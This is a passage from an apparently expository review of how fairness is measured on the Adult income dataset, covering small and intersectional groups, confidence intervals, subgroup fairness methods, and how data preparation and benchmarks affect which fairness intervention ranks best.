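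Equal opportunity is hard to measure when few people in the sample have high incomes. When 1% do, that is 11 people, and only three or four of them are in the test set. The true positive rate for women may depend on one or two people, so it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The classifiers also learn very little from so few examples. On average, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, found 3% of the people with high incomes in these samples, compared with 30% when one person in ten had a high income. An equal opportunity difference near zero may mean only that the model misses almost everyone with a high income in both groups.

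This problem is much less serious in the full dataset than in these samples. About 24% of the people in the full dataset earn more than $50,000, and its test file should include roughly 590 women who do. The warning applies more to small subsets of Adult and to thresholds well above $50,000.

Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that demographic parity and accuracy differences are the most reliable measures for data with few positives, in the sense that their values are stable. But in their experiment, men and women had the same base rate, so base rates could not cause an accuracy gap. On Adult as published, where the base rates differ, a classifier with the same false positive and false negative rates for both sexes can still have a seven-point accuracy gap. That gap would be stable from one sample to the next but a poor guide to how the classifier treats women.

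### Two classes or three

Grazioso and colleagues built a three-class version of Adult to find out what a fairness measure loses when researchers reduce a label with three or more values to two. They kept people earning above $50,000 in one class and split everyone else by education, into those with at most a high-school diploma and those with more. After they deleted incomplete rows, the high-income class had 25% of the people, the less educated low-income class had 39%, and the more educated low-income class had 36%.

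They removed the education columns, which would have revealed part of the answer, and trained a random forest to predict the three classes. They then measured the gaps between men and women in two ways. The first kept all three classes and took the largest gap in any of them. The second merged two of the classes after the model had made its predictions, leaving two classes. The table shows the results of both methods, in percentage points, for the same predictions.

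| Classes compared | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 32.3 | 33.4 | 3.7 |
| High income against the rest | 27.4 | 17.8 | 12.5 |
| Low income, less education against the rest | 4.9 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| Low income, more education against the rest | 32.3 | 33.4 | 3.8 |

The demographic parity difference is either 32 points or less than five, depending on which classes one merges. The gap between men and women is 27.4 points in the high-income class, 4.9 in the less educated low-income class, and 32.3 in the remaining class. Because each person receives exactly one prediction, the largest gap must run in the opposite direction to the other two and equal their sum. If the model places men in the high-income class more often, as classifiers trained on Adult normally do, it must also place them slightly more often in the less educated low-income class.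 It then places women more often in the remaining class.

Merging classes can also exaggerate a gap. Accuracy for men and women differs by 3.7 points with three classes but by 12.5 when the classes are only high income and the rest. This is probably because, as with the logistic regression, far more of the women belong to the common class in the two-class version, and that class is easier to predict. The same merge left the gap between White and Non-White people unchanged at 14.6 points.

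Training a new model on merged labels gave broadly similar results for sex. When the labels separated high income from all other incomes, the demographic parity difference was 26.1 points. This is larger than the usual 18 to 19 points on Adult, probably because Grazioso and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer classes, which leads the model to predict high incomes more often.

They conclude that reducing a label to two classes usually understates disparities and is an unreliable basis for an audit. For demographic parity, part of the understatement follows from how the measure is defined. The three-class figure is the largest of the three one-against-the-rest figures, so none of them can exceed it when the predictions are the same. Their accuracy results are better evidence of distortion because they can move in either direction.

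The three classes also mix income with education. Splitting low-income people by education does not show how far below $50,000 their incomes are, and it is unclear whether a prediction of "low income, more education" would be good or bad for anyone. Grazioso and colleagues made up the label because few real datasets with several classes exist for fairness research. IPUMS Adult offers a more natural test, since its dollar amounts could be divided into three or more income bands for nearly the same people.

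## How reliable are results for small and intersectional groups?

Members of an intersectional group share values on two or more protected attributes. Dividing Adult by both race and sex gives ten such groups, including Black women. Comparing them can reveal disparities that separate comparisons by race and by sex miss. But some of the groups are very small, and a group's true positive rate depends only on its members with incomes above $50,000, who are even fewer.

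### Ten groups by race and sex

| Group | Training file | Above $50,000 | Base rate | Test file | Above $50,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 19,174 | 6,089 | 31.8% | 9,561 | 3,040 |
| White women | 8,642 | 1,028 | 11.9% | 4,385 | 520 |
| Black men | 1,569 | 297 | 18.9% | 808 | 153 |
| Black women | 1,555 | 90 | 5.8% | 753 | 44 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander men | 693 | 233 | 33.6% | 309 | 104 |
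| Asian-Pac-Islander women | 346 | 43 | 12.4% | 171 | 21 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo men | 192 | 24 | 12.5% | 93 | 12 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo women | 119 | 12 | 10.1% | 66 | 7 |
| Other men | 162 | 19 | 11.7% | 89 | 10 |
| Other women | 109 | 6 | 5.5% | 46 | 3 |

The last column is an estimate of how many people in each group of the test file have high incomes, calculated by multiplying the group's base rate in the training file by its size in the test file. The estimates should be close for the large groups but can be far off for the smallest. For "Other", the estimates for men and women add up to about 13 people with high incomes, but the test file has 25.

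White men make up more than three-quarters of the people with high incomes. The training file has almost as many Black women as Black men, but fewer than a third as many Black women as Black men have high incomes. The base rate for Black women is 5.8%, about half the rate for all Black people or for all women, so a reader who saw only those two rates would not expect it to be so low.

Adding age makes the groups even smaller. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) point out in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

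### How uncertain is a rate based on 20 people?

Suppose a classifier finds half of 20 Asian-Pacific Islander women with high incomes, which is about the number in the test file. The standard error measures how far such a rate typically strays from the true one by chance. For a rate p measured on n people, it is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) = 0.112

or about 11 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 28% to 72%. The classifier might really find fewer than a third of such women, or more than two-thirds.

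For the roughly 3,040 White men with high incomes, the same rate of 50% has a standard error of 0.9 points and an interval from 48% to 52%. Nearly all the uncertainty in comparing the two groups therefore comes from the women's rate. The equal opportunity difference would have to exceed 22 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level, so a true difference of ten points would usually go undetected.

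Halving the width of a confidence interval requires four times as many people. Measuring the rate for Asian-Pacific Islander women to within five percentage points would require about 384 women with high incomes. The test set would need about 3,100 Asian-Pacific Islander women to include that many, but Adult has only 517 in its training and test files combined.

### Why the largest gap grows with the number of groups

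Researchers often summarise a comparison of many groups by the largest gap between any two. Chance inflates this figure. Imagine 1,000 people with high incomes and a classifier that has a 50% chance of finding each of them, whatever their group. The true gap is zero. Dividing the people at random into equal groups would nevertheless produce these gaps on average:

| Number of groups | High earners in each | Standard error of each rate | Average largest gap |
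|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 200 | 3.5 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 5 points | 15 points |
| 40 | 25 | 10 points | 43 points |

Smaller groups have noisier rates, and comparing more of them makes it more likely that some rates will be very high and others very low by chance. A paper that compares 40 groups will therefore tend to report a larger gap than one that compares two, even if their classifiers are equally fair.

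Lum and colleagues simulated six common summaries of this kind, including the largest gap and the variance, and all six overstated the true differences. For the variance, the size of the error is known:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

One can therefore estimate the last term and subtract it. Bootstrapping produces confidence intervals by redrawing the data at random many times to see how much a result changes. The redrawing adds its own noise, so these intervals need a larger correction. In simulations with 100 groups, ordinary bootstrap intervals for the variance contained the true value at most 15% of the time, while the corrected intervals contained it at least 93% of the time.

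Lum and colleagues then trained boosted trees on 70% of Adult and compared true positive rates across five races and eight age groups. The ordinary intervals indicated clear differences by both race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero. The rates may still differ. The variance gives every group equal weight, so uncertainty about a few dozen people in the smallest groups can hide a fairly well-measured difference between White and Black people.

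Testing each group separately also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, 40 tests of a perfectly fair classifier give two false alarms on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect.

### Fair by race and by sex, but not by both

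It might seem safer to compare only the large groups, but a classifier can treat men and women alike, and Black and White people alike, while treating Black women very differently from everyone else. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, illustrate this with a classifier that gives a positive prediction to every Black man and every White woman, and to nobody else. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the shares with positive predictions are:

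| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The demographic parity difference is zero for race and zero for sex, yet no Black woman or White man gets a positive prediction. To rule this out, Kearns and colleagues require, for every subgroup in a large family, that

subgroup's share of the population × |subgroup's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

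where γ is a limit the researcher chooses. For the Black women in the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The rate can be the share of positive predictions or the false positive rate.

Their training method is a game between two algorithms. One searches for an accurate classifier, and the other, the auditor, searches for the subgroup on which that classifier violates the limit most. The first then adjusts the classifier to account for the subgroups found so far, and the process repeats.

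In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested the method on Adult with age, race and sex as protected attributes. Agarwal and colleagues' in-training method, set to equalise false positive rates on each attribute separately, reduced the differences between subgroups somewhat but left considerable ones. The subgroup method reduced them much further. On a dataset about law students, however, enforcing fairness on each attribute separately was nearly enough to achieve subgroup fairness as well. Whether the problem arises seems to depend on the data.

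The Adult result has weaknesses. Kearns and colleagues cut the dataset to 2,021 people so that about half had high incomes, which left very few members of the smallest groups. They measured fairness on the training data, so some of the improvement may reflect chance patterns that wouldn't recur in new data. The method also hadn't reached a stable solution for Adult after about 180,000 rounds.

Multiplying a subgroup's gap by its share of the population makes the requirement easier to check, because it allows larger gaps where estimates are noisier, but it also gives small groups less protection. With a limit of γ = 0.01, the rate for Black women, who make up 4.7% of Adult, could differ from the overall rate by 21 percentage points. Women in the "Other" race category make up 0.3%, so even a gap of 100 points would pass.

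Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that weighting a gap by group size lowers the standard for the people that fairness measures should protect. It may also discourage data collection. In their example, a model performs 70 percentage points worse for one group than overall. If the group is 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007. If researchers collect more data and the group becomes 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, so the model looks less fair although its performance hasn't changed.

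### A test that adapts to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test instead of a fixed limit. The test compares a group's share of positive predictions with that of everyone outside the group, and flags the group if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026), includes the same work.

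It starts from four counts, the positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group. If all four are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which compares the gap with its standard error:

standard error² = p(1 − p) ÷ n + q(1 − q) ÷ m

Here p is the share of positive predictions among the group's n members, and q is the share among the other m people. The test flags a gap larger than 1.96 standard errors.

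This formula can fail badly for small groups. If a group has two members and both get negative predictions, p and the first term are both zero, which wrongly implies that two people are enough to establish the group's rate exactly. When any count is below 30, the method therefore switches to a Bayesian test. The test starts with all possible rates equally plausible, uses the counts to update how plausible each rate is, and then draws many plausible values of the gap. It flags the group if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero.

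Ferrara and colleagues trained boosted trees on 20 random splits of Adult. They tested groups defined by race, sex or one of four age bands, then every combination of two or three of these attributes. They give intervals for four groups, here in percentage points, with negative numbers meaning fewer positive predictions than for everyone else:

| Group | People tested | Wald interval | Bayesian interval | Flagged |
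|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 | Yes |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 | Yes |
| Asian-Pac-Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 | No |
| "Other" women under 18 | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 | No |

The two methods give nearly the same intervals for the larger groups. For the group of two, the Wald interval is the narrowest in the table, although it is based on the least data.

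Across all groups and splits, the test flagged 1,097 violations. Ferrara and colleagues chart each group's results but give no separate totals for single attributes, pairs and triples. Their categories produce 11 groups from single attributes, 38 from pairs and 40 from all three, one of which is empty. Testing the other 88 groups on 20 splits gives at most 1,760 results, so the test flagged about 62% of them. Chance alone would flag about 5%. The results are far from independent, though, because the splits reuse the same people and the groups overlap.

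The choice of method changed fairly few of these verdicts. When Ferrara and colleagues used the Wald test for any group with at least one person in each count, the total rose only to 1,159. In their comparison, a fixed limit of ten points flagged some small groups whose gaps could easily be due to chance, and missed some large groups whose gaps were smaller than ten points but clearly not zero.

A flag means that a gap probably exists, but not necessarily that the gap is large enough to matter. For a group as large as the table's Black group, a gap of two points would be enough to produce a flag. Differences in base rates alone can also produce flags, because the test measures demographic parity.

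For very small groups, the Bayesian result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Treating all rates as equally plausible pulls a small group's estimated rate towards 50%, but the classifier gives positive predictions to only about 20% of people in Adult. The two "Other" women under 18 both got negative predictions, yet their estimated rate is 25%, which makes them look slightly advantaged. When the starting assumption was based on the training data instead, the interval for their gap ran from −24.0 to 1.4 points.

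Some groups are too small for the test to flag as disadvantaged, even if all their members receive negative predictions. If 90% of all predictions are negative, a group needs at least 35 members to be flagged. At Adult's rate of about 80%, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 16.

### Improving both kinds of fairness at once

d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, try to reduce single-attribute and intersectional gaps with one method. FairRF starts with 50 random settings for a random forest, keeps those with the best accuracy and demographic parity, and recombines and alters them over 25 rounds. One setting controls how many training rows have their protected value swapped, for instance by recording a woman as a man. Swapping half the values makes the column uninformative. Swapping nearly all of them reverses its meaning, so a model that would have favoured men may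 favour women when it sees the true values. The result is a set of models with different trade-offs, from which the user chooses.

The experiments used the 45,222 complete rows of Adult, with race merged into two groups. Averaged over 20 splits, FairRF compared with an ordinary tuned random forest as follows:

| Measure | Race: ordinary | Race: FairRF | Sex: ordinary | Sex: FairRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
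| Accuracy | 84.1% | 85.5% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Demographic parity difference | 10.2 points | 7.3 points | 19.1 points | 16.4 points |
| Equal opportunity difference | 4.9 points | 3.2 points | 8.0 points | 9.4 points |

FairRF improved all three measures for race. For sex, the demographic parity difference fell, but the equal opportunity difference rose slightly, by less than it typically varied between splits.

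For intersectional fairness, d'Aloisio and colleagues compared FairRF with FairHOME, an earlier method that combines classifiers trained on altered copies of the data. They counted how often each method produced a result that no other result beat on both fairness and predictive performance. FairRF had the higher count for every pair of measures. But the counts pool Adult with two other datasets, so they don't show how much any intersectional gap on Adult shrank. The experiment used only two race categories and two sexes, so the smallest group in Adult was Non-White women, who number roughly 3,000. It provides little evidence about smaller groups of Non-White women.

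### Precise answers or relevant ones

The Non-White group in the test file has about 350 high-income people, so a true positive rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about five points. The margin would be 15 points for Black women and 21 for Asian-Pacific Islander women. The Non-White rate is precise, but it may not match the rate for any race within the group. Readers who want to know about a specific group need its separate rate, even though a large gap between two such rates may be noise.

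Confidence intervals show this uncertainty, and Ding and colleagues reported them for equal opportunity on their reconstruction of Adult. But a wide interval doesn't settle what to conclude. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two rules for judging whether a model performs well enough for every group, rather than equally well. An optimist presumes that it does until the data show otherwise, while a pessimist demands proof. Suppose the classifier again finds half of 20 Asian-Pacific Islander women with high incomes. The optimist would accept that it finds at least 68% of such women, while the pessimist would accept only that it finds at least 32%. For White men, the two figures would be 51.5% and 48.5%.

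The optimist's rule can reward a developer for having little data, since a bad model is then hard to prove bad, while the pessimist's rule can reject a good model for lack of data. The pessimist's rule seems preferable where a mistake would do serious harm. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) also considers statistical reliability during training, using the uncertainty of each measured gap to determine whether to correct it. This avoids correcting gaps that are only noise, but it leans towards the optimist's view that a gap can be left alone until it is proven.

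Another remedy is to borrow information from other groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates each group's result from a pattern fitted to all the groups. These estimates were considerably more accurate than separate ones, especially for small groups. The simplest such pattern adds an effect of race to an effect of sex. It would estimate the rate for Black women partly from the rates for Black men and White women, which works if the two effects add up. In Kearns and colleagues' example they don't, and this pattern would predict a rate of 50% for all four groups. The paper proposes statistical checks of whether the pattern fits, but a poor fit is hard to detect in a small group.

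Setting a minimum group size excludes the noisiest estimates. If a paper required at least 30 high-income people per group in the test file, five of the ten groups would probably qualify: White and Black people of both sexes, and Asian-Pacific Islander men. Readers would learn nothing about the other five, and Lum and colleagues warn that such exclusions can marginalise people further. Reporting the sizes of the omitted groups would at least prevent readers from mistaking missing results for evidence of fairness.

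Only more data can reduce the uncertainty without assuming that groups resemble each other. Adult's size is fixed, but researchers could test on all of it through cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests on each in turn after training on the rest. All 517 Asian-Pacific Islander women would then count towards the result, including about 64 with high incomes, and the margin of error would fall from 21 points to about 12. This estimate holds only if the models trained in each round are similar enough to treat as one. The larger ACS samples can narrow the margin further if the question isn't specifically about people in 1994.

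## Do these choices change which fairness method looks best?

Researchers who propose a fairness intervention usually prepare Adult once, run the new method and several older ones on it, and report which did best. A different preparation can shift every score without changing that conclusion. If two methods leave parity gaps of six and nine points, and another preparation adds four points to both, the first method still has the smaller gap. The ranking changes only when a preparation helps one method more than another. Biswas and Rajan kept the classifier fixed when they tested single preparation steps, so their results don't show whether those steps change the ranking.

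These choices probably affect some fairness methods more than others. Some methods accept only two groups, some need every column as a number, and some rewrite the columns themselves, so how much they can change depends on how many columns remain. The number of columns may partly explain why Zemel and colleagues' method had so little effect in Calmon and colleagues' test, although the two teams also used different measures.

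### One benchmark, several preparations

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark that separates data preparation from the fairness methods. Earlier researchers had often combined the two in their code, which made it hard to run other methods on the same data. For Adult, the benchmark uses only the training file, deletes the 2,399 incomplete rows and randomly splits the remaining 30,162 ten times, with two-thirds used for training each time.

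The benchmark compares four interventions with ordinary classifiers. Feldman and colleagues' method changes each feature so that its values have the same distribution in every group, then trains any classifier on the result. Calders and Verwer's method trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group and adjusts the two models until the gap between groups closes. Kamishima and colleagues' method adds a penalty for unfairness to logistic regression, and Zafar and colleagues' method limits how strongly the classifier's decisions can correlate with the protected attribute.

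Each dataset comes in several versions. One keeps categories as words, another one-hot encodes them, and a third also reduces the protected attribute to the privileged group and everyone else. Calders and Verwer's method and Kamishima and colleagues' method can handle only two groups, so they can't be ranked on a version of Adult with five races, however well they perform on the two-group version.

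Feldman and colleagues' method can use either coding of the protected attribute, so Friedler and colleagues compared its results with detailed groups and with two groups. Accuracy was the same for most classifiers, but the support vector machine was consistently more accurate with two groups. The researchers suspect that larger groups let the method preserve more information, and that the extra one-hot columns in the detailed coding made the classifier's task harder. Disparate impact changed less than accuracy did. The comparison shows that data preparation can favour one variant of a method over another, but Friedler and colleagues don't name the dataset they used, so we can't tell from it whether this happens on Adult.

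The benchmark also calculates the disparate impact ratio in two ways when there are more than two groups. One merges all the unprivileged groups and compares them with the privileged one. The other compares each group separately with the privileged one and averages the ratios. On the labels in Adult's training file the two versions nearly agree, at 0.60 and 0.58. But suppose one method raises the rate of positive predictions for people in the "Other" race category to match the rate for White people, while another raises the rate for Black people from 12% to 16%. If all other predictions match the labels, the results are:

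| Predictions | Average of separate ratios | White / Non-White ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the labels | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Method that helps "Other" people | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Method that helps Black people | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The first method scores better on the average, and the second scores better on the merged ratio. The methods are the same in both columns, but the ranking changes because the average gives the 271 people in the "Other" category as much weight as the 3,124 Black people, while the merged ratio counts everyone equally.

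In the experiments, no intervention was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. On Adult, with race or sex as the protected attribute, each made a slightly different trade-off between accuracy and disparate impact. Zafar and colleagues' method offered perhaps the best balance for sex, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much between random splits that Friedler and colleagues hesitated to prefer it. A paper that used a single split could have ranked it higher or lower by chance. When Friedler and colleagues corrected for race and sex together, the ratios fell between those for race alone and sex alone, and the results of Zafar and colleagues' method varied even more.

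Schelter and colleagues examined the benchmark's code and found faults that could also affect a ranking. The code chose each intervention's settings using the test data, so the scores benefit from information that a method wouldn't have in use. It also tuned the interventions but left the ordinary classifiers underneath some of them at their default settings. Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce the published results directly, partly because the code did not fix the random seed for splitting the data, but they saw similar variation when they used default settings. They conclude that much of the instability in earlier studies came from a lack of tuning. If so, some of the differences between methods on Adult reflect how much effort went into tuning each one.

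### How much do papers disclose?

Readers can check whether a ranking depends on how the data was prepared only if the paper describes the preparation. Simson and colleagues looked for these descriptions in 142 papers on fair classification, which used 36 tabular datasets and gave 280 paper-dataset pairs. They searched the papers, the appendices and any source code, including code they found online that the papers did not mention.

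Of the 280 pairings, 262 involved an ordinary prediction task. In 41 of these (16%), there was too little information to reconstruct what the model predicted, and in 23 (9%), too little to reconstruct the protected attributes. Features were documented less clearly. The information was insufficient in 98 cases, and in another 34 a person familiar with the dataset would have had to guess, so in half of the experiments it was unclear which features the classifier had learned from. Only 108 of the 280 pairings (39%) had source code for the analysis.

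Adult accounts for 84 of the 280, but the paper gives no separate figures for how those 84 prepared it. Simson and colleagues have published their annotations, so someone could calculate these figures. Row counts vary across recent papers on Adult, which suggests that its users prepare it no more consistently than users of other datasets prepare theirs.

Disclosing a choice lets others find mistakes, though it doesn't make the choice correct. Ten of 22 papers on the German Credit dataset reported extracting people's sex from a column that, according to later research, doesn't contain that information. Because the papers disclosed this step, readers can discount their results.

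### Two case studies on other datasets

Simson and colleagues looked closely at how much preparation varies between papers for two datasets, neither of them Adult. The first was COMPAS, which has six racial categories. Of 69 papers that used it, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how they had handled race, and those 59 used eight different schemes. Thirty-eight deleted some groups, 20 merged some, and one left the data unchanged. Fifty-three of the 59 ended up with just two groups. Only the paper that left the data unchanged treated Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

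These counts show how often researchers reduce race to two groups, but not whether doing so changes how fairness methods rank. To test whether such choices affect rankings, Simson and colleagues used Bank, a dataset of telemarketing calls by a Portuguese bank, where the task is to predict whether a client will open a term deposit. Nine papers had used it in seven different ways. These papers used one of two versions of the file, treated age, job or marital status as protected, and split age into two groups in three different ways.

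The researchers recreated all seven set-ups and trained the same 13 models on each, averaging the results over ten random splits. They then ranked the models separately on performance, using the F1 score, and on fairness, using the gap in true positive rates, which they call equalized odds difference.

To compare rankings between set-ups, they used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n models with no ties, it is

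ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

If two of 13 models swap second and twelfth place and the rest keep their ranks, each of the two moves ten places, and the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is 1 − 6 × 200 ÷ 2,184 = 0.45. A few large moves can therefore greatly reduce the agreement between two rankings.

The average correlation between set-ups was 0.75 for performance and 0.04 for fairness. Someone choosing the most accurate model would have picked much the same one whichever paper's preparation they followed, but the fairness ranking in one set-up barely predicted the ranking in another. In one run, the model that came second on fairness under one set-up came second from last under another.

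The figure of 0.04 should be interpreted carefully because the set-ups differ in more than preparation. Some measure fairness by age and others by marital status, and a model that treats young and old clients alike won't necessarily treat married and single ones alike. Within a set-up, the best and worst models were also typically only 0.10 apart on the fairness measure, compared with 0.20 on F1, and small random errors can reorder models with similar scores. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable than those by true positive rates. Simson and colleagues attribute this to sample size, since true positive rates depend on fewer people.

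They then repeated the test with the interventions from Friedler and colleagues' benchmark, ranking them by accuracy and disparate impact. The fairness rankings were again unstable across the seven set-ups. This is the most direct evidence that preparation can change which intervention looks best, but it comes from Bank rather than Adult. On Adult, rankings based on sex are probably steadier because sex has only two values and needs no grouping. Race and age require grouping choices similar to those for age in Bank.

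### Running every combination

Seven set-ups are a small sample of what researchers could have done. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list every reasonable option for every decision, run the experiment on all the combinations and examine the spread of results. Psychologists introduced it in 2016, after many published findings had failed to replicate. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) applied it to fairness in *One Model Many Scores*.

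They didn't use Adult, partly because of its arbitrary income threshold. They chose ACSPublicCoverage, a newer dataset from the American Community Survey, where the task is to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. They considered nine decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Give the model race, sex, both or neither | 4 |
| Drop small racial groups from the training data | 5 |
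| Standardise numeric columns | 2 |
| Bin age | 4 |
| Bin income | 4 |
| Encode ordered categories as integers or one-hot | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| Stratify the split into training and test data | 4 |
| Cutoff for a positive prediction | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 combinations. Across them, the equalized odds difference, measured as the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups, covered the entire possible range from 0 to 1. Some of the low values may come from useless models, since the worst F1 score was also 0 and a model that gives nobody a positive prediction has no gap. But even among models that performed about equally well, the fairness scores varied widely.

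The researchers then estimated how much of the variation each decision explained. Whether and how they stratified the split explained the most, at 37.5%. Stratifying keeps the share of insured people, or of each race, the same in the training and test data. The interaction between stratification and the cutoff explained another 31.3%, and the cutoff alone explained 8.1%. Every other decision or combination explained less than 1%.

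Binning and encoding hardly mattered in this experiment, while stratification, which most papers mention only briefly if at all, mattered a great deal. One likely reason is that fairness was measured by the largest gap between groups. The smallest racial group was about one person in 10,000, so that gap could depend on which few of its members were in the test data. However, the results were much the same when Simson, Pfisterer and Kern repeated the entire analysis with five different random seeds, so stratification had a systematic effect as well. They don't claim that the same decisions would matter most elsewhere. Stratification would probably matter much less in a comparison of only White and Non-White people, as in many papers on Adult.

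A second study kept each model's predictions fixed and changed only the evaluation. The evaluation either kept the racial groups separate or compared White people with everyone else, either included or excluded the groups dropped in training, and used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens. That gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 scores for every model. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. One model, chosen because its scores varied by a typical amount, had an equalized odds difference of 0.64 under the standard evaluation and zero under the most favorable one.

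Neither study ranks fairness interventions, since all the models are ordinary classifiers. But if the same model can score 0.64 or zero depending on how it is evaluated, readers can learn almost nothing from comparing two papers that evaluated their methods differently.

### The same filters in three states

Becker's filters, which removed people who had no working hours or almost no income, are also a form of preparation. *Smallset Timelines* tested two of them on 2015 census data from California, Connecticut and Utah, using four settings. The first kept the usual filters and the $50,000 threshold. The second kept the filters but used each state's median income as the threshold. The third kept those median thresholds but included people who had not worked or had lost money, because a model might have to make predictions about them too. The fourth used this wider population and recalculated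 the medians.

In California, removing two of the usual filters changed the population but not the $36,000 income threshold, and the share of women above that threshold fell from 43.8% to 29.4%. When the researchers trained logistic regression on each version of the data, the demographic parity difference between men and women varied significantly across the four settings in California but not in Connecticut or Utah. In Utah, the equal opportunity difference changed instead.

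The experiment used only one classifier, so it produced no ranking of methods that these choices could change. But it showed that the effect of a data preparation choice can depend on the state as well as the measure, so the result of a robustness check in one state, or on one dataset, may not hold for another.

### The case for standard loaders

One response to this variety is for everyone to use the same ready-made version of a dataset. If two methods run on identical data, differences in preparation can't explain why one did better. A shared version also saves work and prevents some mistakes, such as treating question marks as missing in one of Adult's files but not the other. Friedler and colleagues recommend that comparisons use the same preparation for every method.

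*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, the December 2025 paper that considers such benchmarks ready for use without further cleaning, follows this advice in most respects. It uses the same datasets, classifiers and measures as recent comparisons, loads the data with AIF360 and tests its new method against five others on 20 random splits. Its results are therefore far easier to compare with earlier ones than if it had prepared the data in its own way.

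But studies that use the same toolkit don't necessarily use the same data. The paper lists Adult with 48,842 people and seven features. AIF360's default version has 45,222 people, and its reduced version has all 48,842 but only four features. Either someone prepared the data in a third way, or the paper's figures describe the raw table rather than the data the classifiers received. For COMPAS, the paper lists 7,214 people. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025), whose software is built on the same toolkit, reports COMPAS counts that add up to 5,278.

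Nor does a fixed preparation produce a single winner. The new method in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* changes the recorded group of some privileged people with positive labels until the protected attribute and the label are uncorrelated. For sex on the whole of Adult, that would mean recording about 2,770 of the 9,920 high-income men as women. A second version of the method searches for the proportion that gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness. These are their gaps between racial groups on Adult, in percentage points:

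| Classifier | Demographic parity: calculated | Demographic parity: searched | Equal opportunity: calculated | Equal opportunity: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Support vector machine | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| XGBoost | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| LightGBM | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Random forest | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Neural network | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

On demographic parity, the calculated version ties or wins with all six classifiers. On equal opportunity, it wins with the two boosted-tree classifiers, XGBoost and LightGBM, and loses with the other four. The differences are only one or two points after rounding, so some may be noise. Still, testing only boosted trees would have led to the opposite conclusion about equal opportunity from testing only logistic regression, even with the same dataset prepared the same way.

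### A standard benchmark tested on Adult

Oldfield and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They warn that small differences in how researchers remove outliers or split data can change reported results considerably, and they offer a standard pipeline as the remedy. Their August 2025 framework, which shares the name FairPrep with Schelter and colleagues' earlier tool, compares interventions that alter the data before training. It divides the data into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and records accuracy and fairness at 99 cutoffs for a positive prediction, so users can see how much a result depends on the cutoff.

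The framework also measures the altered data before any model learns from them. For men and women in Adult, it gives:

| Intervention | People labelled positive | Disparate impact ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 0.36 | 19.5 |
| Reweighing | 23.9% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Zemel and colleagues' method | 9.5% | 0.60 | 4.3 |
| Disparate impact remover | 23.9% | 0.36 | 19.5 |
| Calmon and colleagues' method | 25.2% | 0.82 | 5.0 |

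Calmon and colleagues' method scores much better than Zemel and colleagues' on the ratio but slightly worse on the difference. This is because Zemel and colleagues' method reduced the number of people labelled positive from 11,687 to 4,664. When few people of either sex are labelled positive, the difference in percentage points can't be large.

Reweighing comes first because of how it works. It gives every person a weight equal to

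(share in the group × share with the label) ÷ share with both

so a high-income woman in Adult counts as about 2.2 people and a high-income man as about 0.8. The formula makes the weighted labels independent of sex, so the perfect score follows from the arithmetic and would be the same on any dataset.

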